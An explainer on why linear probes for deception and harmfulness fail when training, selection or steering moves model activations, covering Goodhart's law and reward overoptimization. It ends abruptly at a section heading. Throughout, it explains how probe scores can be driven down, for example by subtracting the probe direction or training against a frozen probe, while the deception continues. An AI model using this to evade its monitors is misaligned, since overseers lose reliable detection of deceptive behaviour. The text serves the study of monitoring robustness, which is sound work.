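# Why linear probes fail when optimization moves activations off their training distribution

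## What is a linear probe, and what counts as leaving its training distribution?

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal state to estimate whether some property is present, such as whether a user's request is harmful or the answer the model is writing is deceptive. The probe multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff, which takes very little compute. Researchers choose the weights using examples of the network in ordinary use. The weights can stop working when training, search or direct editing changes the internal state in ways those examples did not cover. When that happens, the probe still returns a score that looks normal.

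Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes on image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in the network without influencing it. In much of the research on probe failure, people instead use a probe's score to change the model, then ask whether the score is still informative.

### Activations and the residual stream

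A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer in a stack computes something from the vector at a token's position and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

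An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. Layers read from the residual stream and write to it by linear operations, so different directions of the same vector can carry different information. If harmfulness has its own direction, a weighted sum of h's entries can detect it.

### Fitting the weights

To build a probe, researchers collect examples with labels (deceptive or honest, say), run the model on them and record the activation at a chosen layer. They then fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score

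s = w·h + b

comes out high for examples with the property and low for the rest. The model itself does not change while they do this.

Two fitting methods are common. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that minimize the average of log(1 + e^(−y·s)) over the examples, where y is +1 for an example with the property and −1 for one without it. This loss is large when the score s has the wrong sign. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits its linear probes for deception and sabotage this way, one at each of six layers. The other method computes w directly as the difference between the mean activations of the two classes, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, which points from the average negative example to the average positive one.

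Logistic regression and difference of means can give different probe directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, consider a dataset in which a second feature varies independently of truth, along a direction that is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the second feature's interference. Given unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, it converges to Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how the activation's components vary together within each class. The tilt helps on data like the training data, but it also builds that data's statistics into the probe. Marks and Tegmark leave out the Σ⁻¹ correction when they test a difference-of-means probe on a different dataset.

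For example, take a three-dimensional probe with w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0), b = −1.0 and a threshold of 0. The activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) scores 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 1.6, so the probe flags it. The activation h = (1, 1, 0.5) scores 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the probe does not flag it.

Real probes work the same way, but with thousands of dimensions and a rule for handling many tokens. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied whether Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct represents the difference between a test and real use. They wrote pairs of prompts that asked whether an evaluation was under way and differed only in the answer, yes or no. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two answers at each of the model's 80 layers and kept the layer that worked best. To score a new prompt, they computed the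 dot product of this difference with the activation at every token and averaged the results. They chose the threshold on one dataset and reused it on all the others, a routine step that often causes problems.

Safety researchers use such probes in three main ways. Truth probes estimate whether a model treats a statement as true, which may differ from what it writes. Deception probes look for lies or sabotage that the visible text does not reveal. Harmfulness probes screen requests and answers for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that informed probes now running in Gemini, Google's language model, to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive because they cheaply reuse activations that the model has to compute anyway, whereas checking every conversation with a second language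 model could double the cost.

### AUROC and recall measure different things

Papers usually emphasize AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports 0.999 for a deception probe on the smallest model it tests, which has one billion parameters. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one. The monitor's performance is measured by its recall, the share of positives that score above the threshold, and its false-positive rate, the share of negatives that do.

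Suppose three deceptive answers score 3, 4 and 5, three honest ones score 0, 1 and 2, and the threshold is 2.5. AUROC is 1 and recall is 100%. If every score then drops by 2, the deceptive answers score 1, 2 and 3 and the honest ones −2, −1 and 0. Every deceptive answer still outranks every honest one, so AUROC is still 1, but only one deceptive answer clears the threshold, so recall falls to 33%.

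Even before the distribution shifts, a probe with a high AUROC can miss many attacks once a threshold is fixed. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. A linear probe on Llama-2 had a mean AUROC of 0.950 across twelve families of jailbreak. With the threshold set to allow 5% false positives on real users' prompts, it caught 71% of the attacks on average, and at 1% it caught 36%. The stricter figure matters more in practice, because nearly all traffic is harmless and even a 1% false positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms per million requests. A threshold set to allow 5% false positives on a curated set of harmless instructions flagged 20% of real users' prompts.

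When a probe is applied to new data, its threshold may fail, or it may no longer rank examples correctly. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, fitted difference-of-means probes for rule violations in 20 regulatory domains and tested each on the other domains. Mean AUROC, which measures ranking, fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. However, a threshold set for 5% false positives produced 26% or more in the worst 5% of domain pairs, and recall at a fixed threshold fell as low as 25%. Choosing a new threshold corrects this kind of failure, but not the kind found in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), where the AUROC of harmfulness probes fell from at least 0.996 on their source data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on closely matched harmful and harmless requests. Even with new thresholds chosen on matched examples, the error was still 23 to 33%. A report that a probe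 "held up" or "broke" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measurement it is based on.

### Readable does not mean used

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that a property can be predicted from the activations, but not that the model's own computation depends on the direction w. There is fairly strong evidence that it often does not.

Marks and Tegmark tested this by adding a truth probe's direction to the activations of false statements and measuring how far the model moved toward labeling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model was as confident as it is for true statements. On LLaMA-2-13B, with probes fitted on statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish vocabulary, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements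 about equally well. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar problem with a model they had instructed to underperform on a test. Adding their evaluation probes' directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while appending a sentence to the prompt recovered 83%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, removed internal features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the model's next-token prediction. On the small model Gemma-2-2B, the average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted token never changed. For truthfulness, however, a similar removal changed the token in a quarter of cases.

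A model may also have many usable directions for one property. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction that encoded deception, projected it out and looked for another. The count ranged from 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others. Training isn't always needed to make a variable linearly readable, either. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026), a network with random, untrained weights allowed an almost perfect linear readout of two hidden variables once it was about 100 units wide.

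If a model's behavior does not depend on its activations along w, training can change the model's score along w without changing that behavior.

### Three ways for activations to move

A probe's training distribution is the range and mixture of activations used to fit it. An activation can leave this distribution by lying far outside the range of the training examples, or by combining familiar features in proportions that the examples never contained. Leaving the distribution is a matter of degree, and how it harms a linear score depends on geometry.

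The simplest way for activations to leave a probe's training distribution is for the inputs to change while the model stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on short prompts and averaged its scores over each prompt's tokens. At one fixed threshold, the probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts. The long prompts, which were not designed to fool the probe, surrounded a malicious request with whole code repositories, and averaging over so much harmless text dilutes the signal.

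Activations also move when the model's weights change. Further training alters what each layer adds to the residual stream, so the same prompt produces a different h. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that the score of a frozen probe, one whose weights stay fixed during training, can then fall while the unwanted behavior continues. The extreme case is moving a probe to a different model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes designed to transfer between models. On one safety dataset, at a 10% false-positive rate, their recall was 82% when they were fitted and tested on the same model and 55% when they were tested on a different one.

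Finally, a person can edit the activations directly while the model runs. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a chosen vector and α sets its strength. The prompt and weights stay the same, but later layers receive a vector that the model might never have produced on its own.

### Passive shift and optimization

Any of these changes is a passive shift if it happens without regard to the probe, and optimization if something selects for the probe's score. A user who pastes in a long codebase causes a passive shift, while an attacker who tries thousands of phrasings until the score drops is optimizing the inputs. Fine-tuning a model on medical text may move the activations a long way, but the shift is still passive because the training doesn't select for activations that the probe misclassifies.

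Selecting answers for low deception scores favors the deceptive answers that the probe misses. Suppose a probe wrongly clears 1% of a model's deceptive answers. If someone samples 100 deceptive answers independently and keeps the one with the lowest score, the chance that it has fooled the probe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though the probe's error rate on individual answers is still 1%. Stronger selection can also reach activations where the score no longer has its usual relation to the property, a failure known as extremal Goodhart.

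The procedure in that example is best-of-N, the mildest common form of optimization. It samples N outputs and keeps the one with the best score. It doesn't change the model, so each candidate is still something the model would ordinarily write. Sadhu and colleagues used best-of-N to rank candidate responses by their compliance score, and raised the share that passed an automatic check of instruction-following by 5.2 percentage points.

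In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the probe's score enters the reward, and each update makes high-reward answers more likely. The basic method needs only the score, not w. Over many updates, the model's weights change and its activations drift as a result. Researchers have also used probe scores to label which of two answers a model should prefer, and then trained on those labels.

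Gradient training through the probe is more direct. The training algorithm computes how each model weight affects the score and adjusts the weights to lower it. Since the score is w·h + b, its gradient with respect to the activation h is w, so the pressure on h is along the probe's direction. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the loss for a single linear probe is max(0, 1 + s) at each token, which is zero once the score s is −1 or lower. A second term, a KL divergence, penalizes the model for departing from its original outputs on harmless prompts.

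Steering becomes optimization when someone chooses the vector for its effect on the probe's score. In the toy example above, subtracting w from h lowers the score by |w|² = 0.64 + 0.25 + 1.0 = 1.89, from 1.6 to −0.29. This removes the flag whether or not the model's behavior changes.

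## Why does optimizing a proxy carry it to places where it fails?

Training a model against a probe, or picking outputs by their probe scores, uses the score as a measurable proxy for honesty, harmlessness or some other goal. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Some only make optimization improve the goal less than the score suggests, while others make optimization work against the goal.

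Below, a higher proxy score always counts as better, so for a deception probe with score s, the proxy is −s and the goal is honesty.

### Four routes to failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four routes by which a proxy and its goal come apart.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. If someone samples 100 answers and keeps the one that a probe rates most honest, its high score comes partly from the answer's honesty and partly from an error in the probe's reading that happened to raise the score.

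Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches states unlike those where people observed the proxy's relation to the goal. For example, a probe may separate honest from deceptive answers well in ordinary use, but long training against it may produce activations for which its weights have little relation to honesty.

In causal failure, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything. Similarly, subtracting w from an activation, as in the earlier toy example, lowers the deception score without reducing deception.

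Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own goals. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can rephrase the request until a harmfulness probe stops flagging it. A model could also be that agent if it had aims its developers did not share and some control over its activations.

The routes often occur together. For example, training a model against a probe selects for noise, moves the activations and intervenes on the network that produces them. Regressional and extremal failure are the easiest to confuse because the proxy rises faster than the goal in both.

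### Noise alone does not reverse the gain

Suppose the proxy is P = G + Z, where G is the goal and Z is independent noise, and both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Given a proxy score p, the expected goal is

E[G | P = p] = p · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)) = p/2.

On average, half of any excess in the proxy score reflects the goal and the rest is chance. The best of 100 answers has an expected proxy score of about 3.5 and an expected goal value of 1.8. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 5.4 and 2.7. The expected goal value keeps rising with more answers, even as the gap between it and the proxy score widens.

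*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this rule for any two variances and shows that it holds approximately when the noise has another shape but stays within narrow bounds. If noise of this kind were the only problem, pushing the proxy higher would always help, though by less than the rise in the proxy. A developer who knew the variances could discount the score, and the discount would not change which answer ranks first.

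### Extrapolation can reverse it

A proxy can also fail when there is no noise. Suppose the goal depends on a feature x as x − 0.1x², and every training example has x between 0 and 1. Over that range, the proxy P = x is never off by more than 0.1 and ranks every pair of examples correctly. Beyond it, the goal peaks at 2.5 when x is 5 and falls back to zero when x is 10, where the proxy is 10. Discounting the proxy doesn't help, because any positive multiple of x still increases with x. More held-out examples from the same range don't help either, because the proxy ranks those correctly too.

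Manheim and Garrabrant call this version of extremal failure model insufficiency, in which the learned relation is a simplification that works only near the data. They warn in particular about fitting a low-degree polynomial where the higher-order terms happen to be small. A linear probe is such a polynomial, with degree one. Their other version is a change in regime, in which the relation itself differs away from the data. For example, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmosphere's boundary layer. Such a change could affect a probe if further training led the model to represent deception along a new direction.

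*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It argues that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply as optimization gets stronger. Best-of-N with a small N mostly selects typical outputs, but longer training may produce atypical ones.

### Reward models as evidence about probes

The best measurements of this effect come from reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then optimize a language model for the predicted preference. A standard reward model is a language model with an added layer that turns its last activations, h, into one number using the same formula as a linear probe, w·h + b.

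Reward models differ from probes in two ways that limit the analogy. First, developers usually train the whole reward model, not just the last layer, so its activations adapt to make quality easier to read out, whereas training a probe leaves the activations unchanged. Training the whole network could fit the goal more closely, but it also gives the network more chances to learn quirks of its data. The second difference is a disadvantage for probes. A probe reads the activations of the model being trained, which can change while the text stays the same. A reward model is a separate network that reads finished text, so the model being trained can affect its score only by writing something different.

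Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels cost too much for the thousands of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

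They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy (the model, seen as a rule for choosing outputs) and the original one. For best-of-N there is a formula. An answer that beats a fraction u of all answers becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely to be the one kept, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the kept answers gives

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

This comes to 3.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N = 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. The formula assumes that no two samples are the same. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the KL. For example, if a model has two equally likely outputs, the true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, because each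 one is very improbable.

With d as the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α sets the early climb and β the later drag. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Setting the derivative of the reinforcement-learning curve to zero puts its peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain vanishes about 2.7 times further out. This second formula cannot hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite. The first passed a real test: the researchers chose it using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

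Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly, and more training data also helped. Policy size made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold score at almost the same KL as the smaller one.

Results for a single question can differ a lot from the averages. When a language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was a sponge, which is correct. Out of 100 answers, it was a tornado, which had nearly four times the sponge's proxy score but a much lower gold score. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's.

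Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. If the proxy differed from the gold score only by independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy did, but in their experiments it fell. They suggest answer length as an example of extremal failure. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and optimization then lengthens answers past the point where length helps. They argue by elimination and acknowledge that noise with another distribution could also explain the fall. They did not expect adversarial failure from models as weak as theirs.

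More recent work has asked how much the training data can buy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and varied the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. In their theory, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed KL and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), the comparisons hold no more information to exploit, and further optimization only adds risk. If p is 1, raising M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, lifts the data's ceiling by only about 37%. The measured peaks fit a curve in √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise, although for the smallest proxy log M fitted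 almost as well. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, which is harsh on a network that generalizes. It still suggests that collecting more labels is a slow way to make a probe safe to optimize.

Sometimes optimizing a proxy doesn't improve the true reward even at first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used reinforcement learning for legal reasoning, with a proxy reward based on surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the proxy rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The features shifted until they reached the limit on answer length.

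### When errors have heavy tails

Noise can reverse the gain if it occasionally takes extreme values. Suppose the goal is normal with variance 1, and the proxy equals the goal except that a glitch adds 10 points to one answer in 1,000, at random. A sample of 100 answers usually contains no glitch, and the answer with the highest proxy score has an expected goal of about 2.3. A sample of 1,000 contains at least one glitch 63% of the time, in which case a glitched answer scores highest whatever its quality, and the expected goal drops to 1.4. At 3,000 it is 0.9. With still more samples the goal would recover, because selection could choose the best among many glitched answers, but it doesn't recover if ever larger glitches exist.

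A distribution is heavy-tailed when the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The usual example is a power law, where the chance falls like 1/x^b. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring fraction of options, assuming the error is independent of the goal. When both the goal and the error are normal, the correlation falls toward zero extremely slowly. When the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero at some threshold, and the goal stays level as the proxy rises further. They call this a weak Goodhart's law because further selection neither helps nor harms. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among the top options turns negative. They call this a strong Goodhart's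 law because further selection does harm.

Suppose a proxy has an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal. By their estimates, if its error is normal, selection stays useful down to roughly the top one in 50 billion. If the error is heavy-tailed, selection may become counterproductive once it is stricter than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A probe's accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how hard anyone can select on its score, unless they also know how its rare errors behave.

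"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected goal returns to its original average as the proxy threshold rises. The selected answers are then no better or worse on average than unselected ones.

Selection can push the goal below that average only if the error depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance. The goal still rises without limit, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected options vanishes, and the paper calls this outcome benign. In the second, the goal has an exponential distribution, and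 the error follows a power law and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection then drives the goal toward its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the chance of an error larger than x falls like 1/x², doubling the proxy threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter in the limit; with 1/x³ it cuts it to an eighth. This is one constructed example, but it shows that the weight of the tail alone does not determine how selection affects the goal.

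Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact when the goal is more than one standard deviation from its mean and noisy otherwise, with errors that average zero at every value of the goal. Extreme proxy scores come almost entirely from middling options with large errors, so strong selection on the proxy does not improve the goal. A probe that is accurate on clear cases but inaccurate on ambiguous ones would have the same weakness.

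### The angle between proxy and goal

A proxy can fail even when it and the goal are both linear everywhere and neither is noisy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) represents a policy as a vector recording how often it takes each action in each situation. The policy's expected reward is the dot product of that vector with a reward vector, much as a probe's score is the dot product of w with an activation. The proxy reward and the true reward are two directions, and the angle between them measures how well they agree. If the angle is below 90 degrees, optimizing the proxy raises both rewards at first.

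Optimizing a proxy can start to lower the goal once it reaches a limit on what is possible. Suppose the proxy is x + y and the goal is x, so their directions are 45 degrees apart, and that x cannot be negative and 2x + y cannot exceed 3. Starting from (0, 0), the steepest path for the proxy runs diagonally until it meets the second limit at (1, 1), where the proxy is 2 and the goal is 1. The only way to raise the proxy further is to move along that limit to (0, 3), where the proxy is 3 and the goal is back to 0.

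Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such reversals occur in small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated decision problems, using proxies at various angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Smaller angles made this less likely.

They also derive a stopping rule. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example above, that rate drops from 1.41 to 0.45 at the limit, below the cutoff of 1, so training stops with the goal at its peak. The rule prevented every reversal in their experiments, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has no guarantee if the true angle is larger than θ.

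In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can predict the point where a proxy will fail without a mathematical description of the gap between proxy and goal, and that outright harm is plausibly the default result of strong optimization. The second claim fits poorly with a reversal rate below one in five, though the environments in which that rate was measured were tiny. The first claim is more persuasive. Gao and colleagues predicted a curve well beyond their data, but they had gold scores to fit it to, whereas a developer who trains against a probe has labels mainly for activations the model produced before that training.

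### What a KL penalty can prevent

The usual safeguard in RLHF is to subtract from the reward a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy, which keeps its outputs near those the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty acted like early stopping. It stopped the policy from moving as far, but did not change the gold score the policy reached at a given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

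In theory, how well the KL penalty works again depends on the tails of the reward distribution. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the tails of the reward under the original policy limit how much the reward can rise for a given KL divergence. The optimal policy under a KL limit multiplies each output's original probability by the exponential of its reward divided by a constant. When rewards are bounded, best-of-N comes close to this policy, according to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026). When rewards are heavy-tailed, the KL limit no longer restrains the proxy reward.

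Kwa and colleagues prove the last point by construction. Suppose the chance that an output's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³, so a reward above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs once in 200 gains at least 5 points of average reward with a KL of only about 0.07 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two random answers. Raising t can make the KL arbitrarily small while preserving the gain, and the true goal need not improve at all. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, however, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true goal without limit.

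Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on text from a chat model looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with unusually high reward found only very improbable ones. Using the best of them 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by a few hundredths of a point. Yet Gao and colleagues had seen the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that error and goal are not independent, because outputs with a large error also have features that people dislike. They say a stronger search might still find heavy tails, or OpenAI's models might have had them even though the open ones did not.

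A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, and some probe training already bounds the reward by using the loss max(0, 1 + s) described earlier. The bound does not help if the probe's errors within that range depend on the goal.

Probes have a further weakness that reward models don't, because a KL penalty compares the model's outputs before and after training, while a probe reads its activations. A probe's score can fall sharply while the predicted token stays the same, as in Palit and colleagues' toxicity experiment. If the output probabilities also stay the same, the KL penalty is zero, however far the activations move.

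## How does a linear readout go wrong when activations move?

A penalty on a model's outputs still lets its activations move, and the effect on a probe depends on how they move relative to the probe's weights w. A linear score weighs the evidence correctly when the training activations follow a particular distribution. Optimization can make that score unreliable in four main ways: the activations can shift, the direction that encodes the property can rotate, a confound can stop tracking the property, or the property can become encoded in a direction along which the training examples never varied. Small invented examples show how much accuracy the probe loses in each case and whether a new probe could recover it.

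### When a linear score is justified

Suppose the activations of each class follow a normal distribution, with mean μ⁺ for positives and μ⁻ for negatives, and both classes share the covariance matrix Σ. The density of a class with mean μ at the point h is then proportional to exp(−½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)). Let π⁺ and π⁻ be the shares of positives and negatives. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more likely h is to be positive than negative:

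log-odds = ½(h − μ⁻)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ⁻) − ½(h − μ⁺)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ⁺) + log(π⁺/π⁻).

Both products contain the term ½hᵀΣ⁻¹h. It cancels because Σ is the same for both classes, a step that *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) also uses. What remains is linear in h:

log-odds = w·h + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻) and b = −½w·(μ⁺ + μ⁻) + log(π⁺/π⁻).

In one dimension, with means 2 and 0, a variance of 1 and equally common classes, this gives w = 2 and b = −2. An activation of 1 scores 0, so the odds are even. An activation of 2 scores 2, so the odds are e², or about 7 to 1, in favor of positive. In Marks and Tegmark's geometric description, rescaling the activation space so that the noise has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations turns the rule into a projection onto the line between the class means.

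A linear classifier can work well even when activations are not normal or the classes have different covariances, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) shows with a simple example. But when the covariances differ, the log-odds include a quadratic term, which matters most far from the data. Suppose the positives have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the negatives have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The true log-odds are 0.69 − (h − 2)²/2 + h²/8. They equal 1.2 at h = 2 but fall below zero when h exceeds 4.6, because the wider negative class supplies most of the extreme values. Fewer than 1% of examples lie that far out, so these examples hardly affect the fit or the accuracy on held-out data. A linear score that rises between 0 and 2 keeps rising past 4.6, even though examples there are more likely to be negative.

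### Confidence grows without limit

Logistic regression converts a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In the earlier three-dimensional example, with w = (0.8, −0.5, 1.0), the activation (2, −1, 0.5) scored 1.6, which gives a probability of 83%. Adding w to the activation raises the score by 1.89 and the probability to 97%. Adding 5w instead raises the probability to 99.998%. The calculation does not account for whether any training example was near the new activation.

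Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network, whose units set negative inputs to zero and pass positive ones through, divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in some class arbitrarily close to 1. A linear probe is the simplest case, with a single region. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't help because the scores still grow without limit. Radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

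The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Steering has no such limit, because the strength α can be arbitrarily large. Further training moves activations only as far as the updated weights carry them, so the steady rise toward the limit is more relevant there than the limit itself.

Accounting for the uncertainty that a finite dataset leaves in w can limit the probe's confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a normal distribution around the fitted weights and average the predicted probability over it. Far from the data, the uncertainty in the score grows as fast as the score, so the confidence levels off below 1. For a one-dimensional probe whose weight is 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary probability at h = 1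 is 88% and the averaged one is about 85%. At h = 10, the ordinary probability rounds to 100%, while the averaged one is about 96% and barely rises as h grows further.

But Kristiadi and colleagues also prove that their approximation does not move the decision boundary, so every activation stays on the same side of a 50% threshold. The approximation makes the probe less confident in a wrong answer, but the probe still classifies a deceptive response as honest if its activation has crossed to the honest side.

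### The activations shift

Suppose a deception probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centered at +2 for deceptive answers and −2 for honest ones. At a threshold of 0, recall is Φ(2) = 97.7%, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest one has mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so AUROC is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998.

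Now suppose training adds the same vector v to every activation, with w·v = −4. The deceptive scores then center on −2 and the honest ones on −6. Recall drops to 2.3%, but AUROC is still 0.998 because the shift doesn't change the order of the scores. Moving the threshold to −4 restores the original performance. Only the component of v along w affects the scores, so even a much larger shift perpendicular to w would leave them unchanged.

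A shift like this is a natural result of training a model through a probe. The score's gradient is w for every input, so a weight update that adds a common offset can lower all the scores without distinguishing deceptive answers from honest ones. Under the loss max(0, 1 + s), a shift of −4 raises the share of deceptive answers with zero loss from 0.1% to 84%. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models trained against frozen probes quickly moved their activations across the decision boundary and kept the unwanted behavior.

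Selection can do the same without gradients. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) analyzes a search that draws N random changes to a model's weights and keeps the most useful one. When the effect is roughly linear, the best of 100 draws moves about 2.5 standard deviations in the useful direction, regardless of the number of dimensions. Its average movement in any perpendicular direction is zero. They note that the theory also covers searches for steering vectors, so repeatedly picking the perturbation that most lowers a probe's score would push the activations along −w.

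Scores also shift without optimization. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test suite. The same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, where toxic prompts tended to score lower. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately on the second benchmark, so a shift in scores doesn't fully explain the drop.

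The outcome is much worse if only the deceptive answers move. In the example, most honest answers already score below −1 and add no loss, so the loss comes mainly from the deceptive ones. If the network can distinguish the two, it can lower the deceptive answers' scores by 4 and leave the honest ones unchanged. Both classes then center on −2, AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold separates them.

### The concept direction turns

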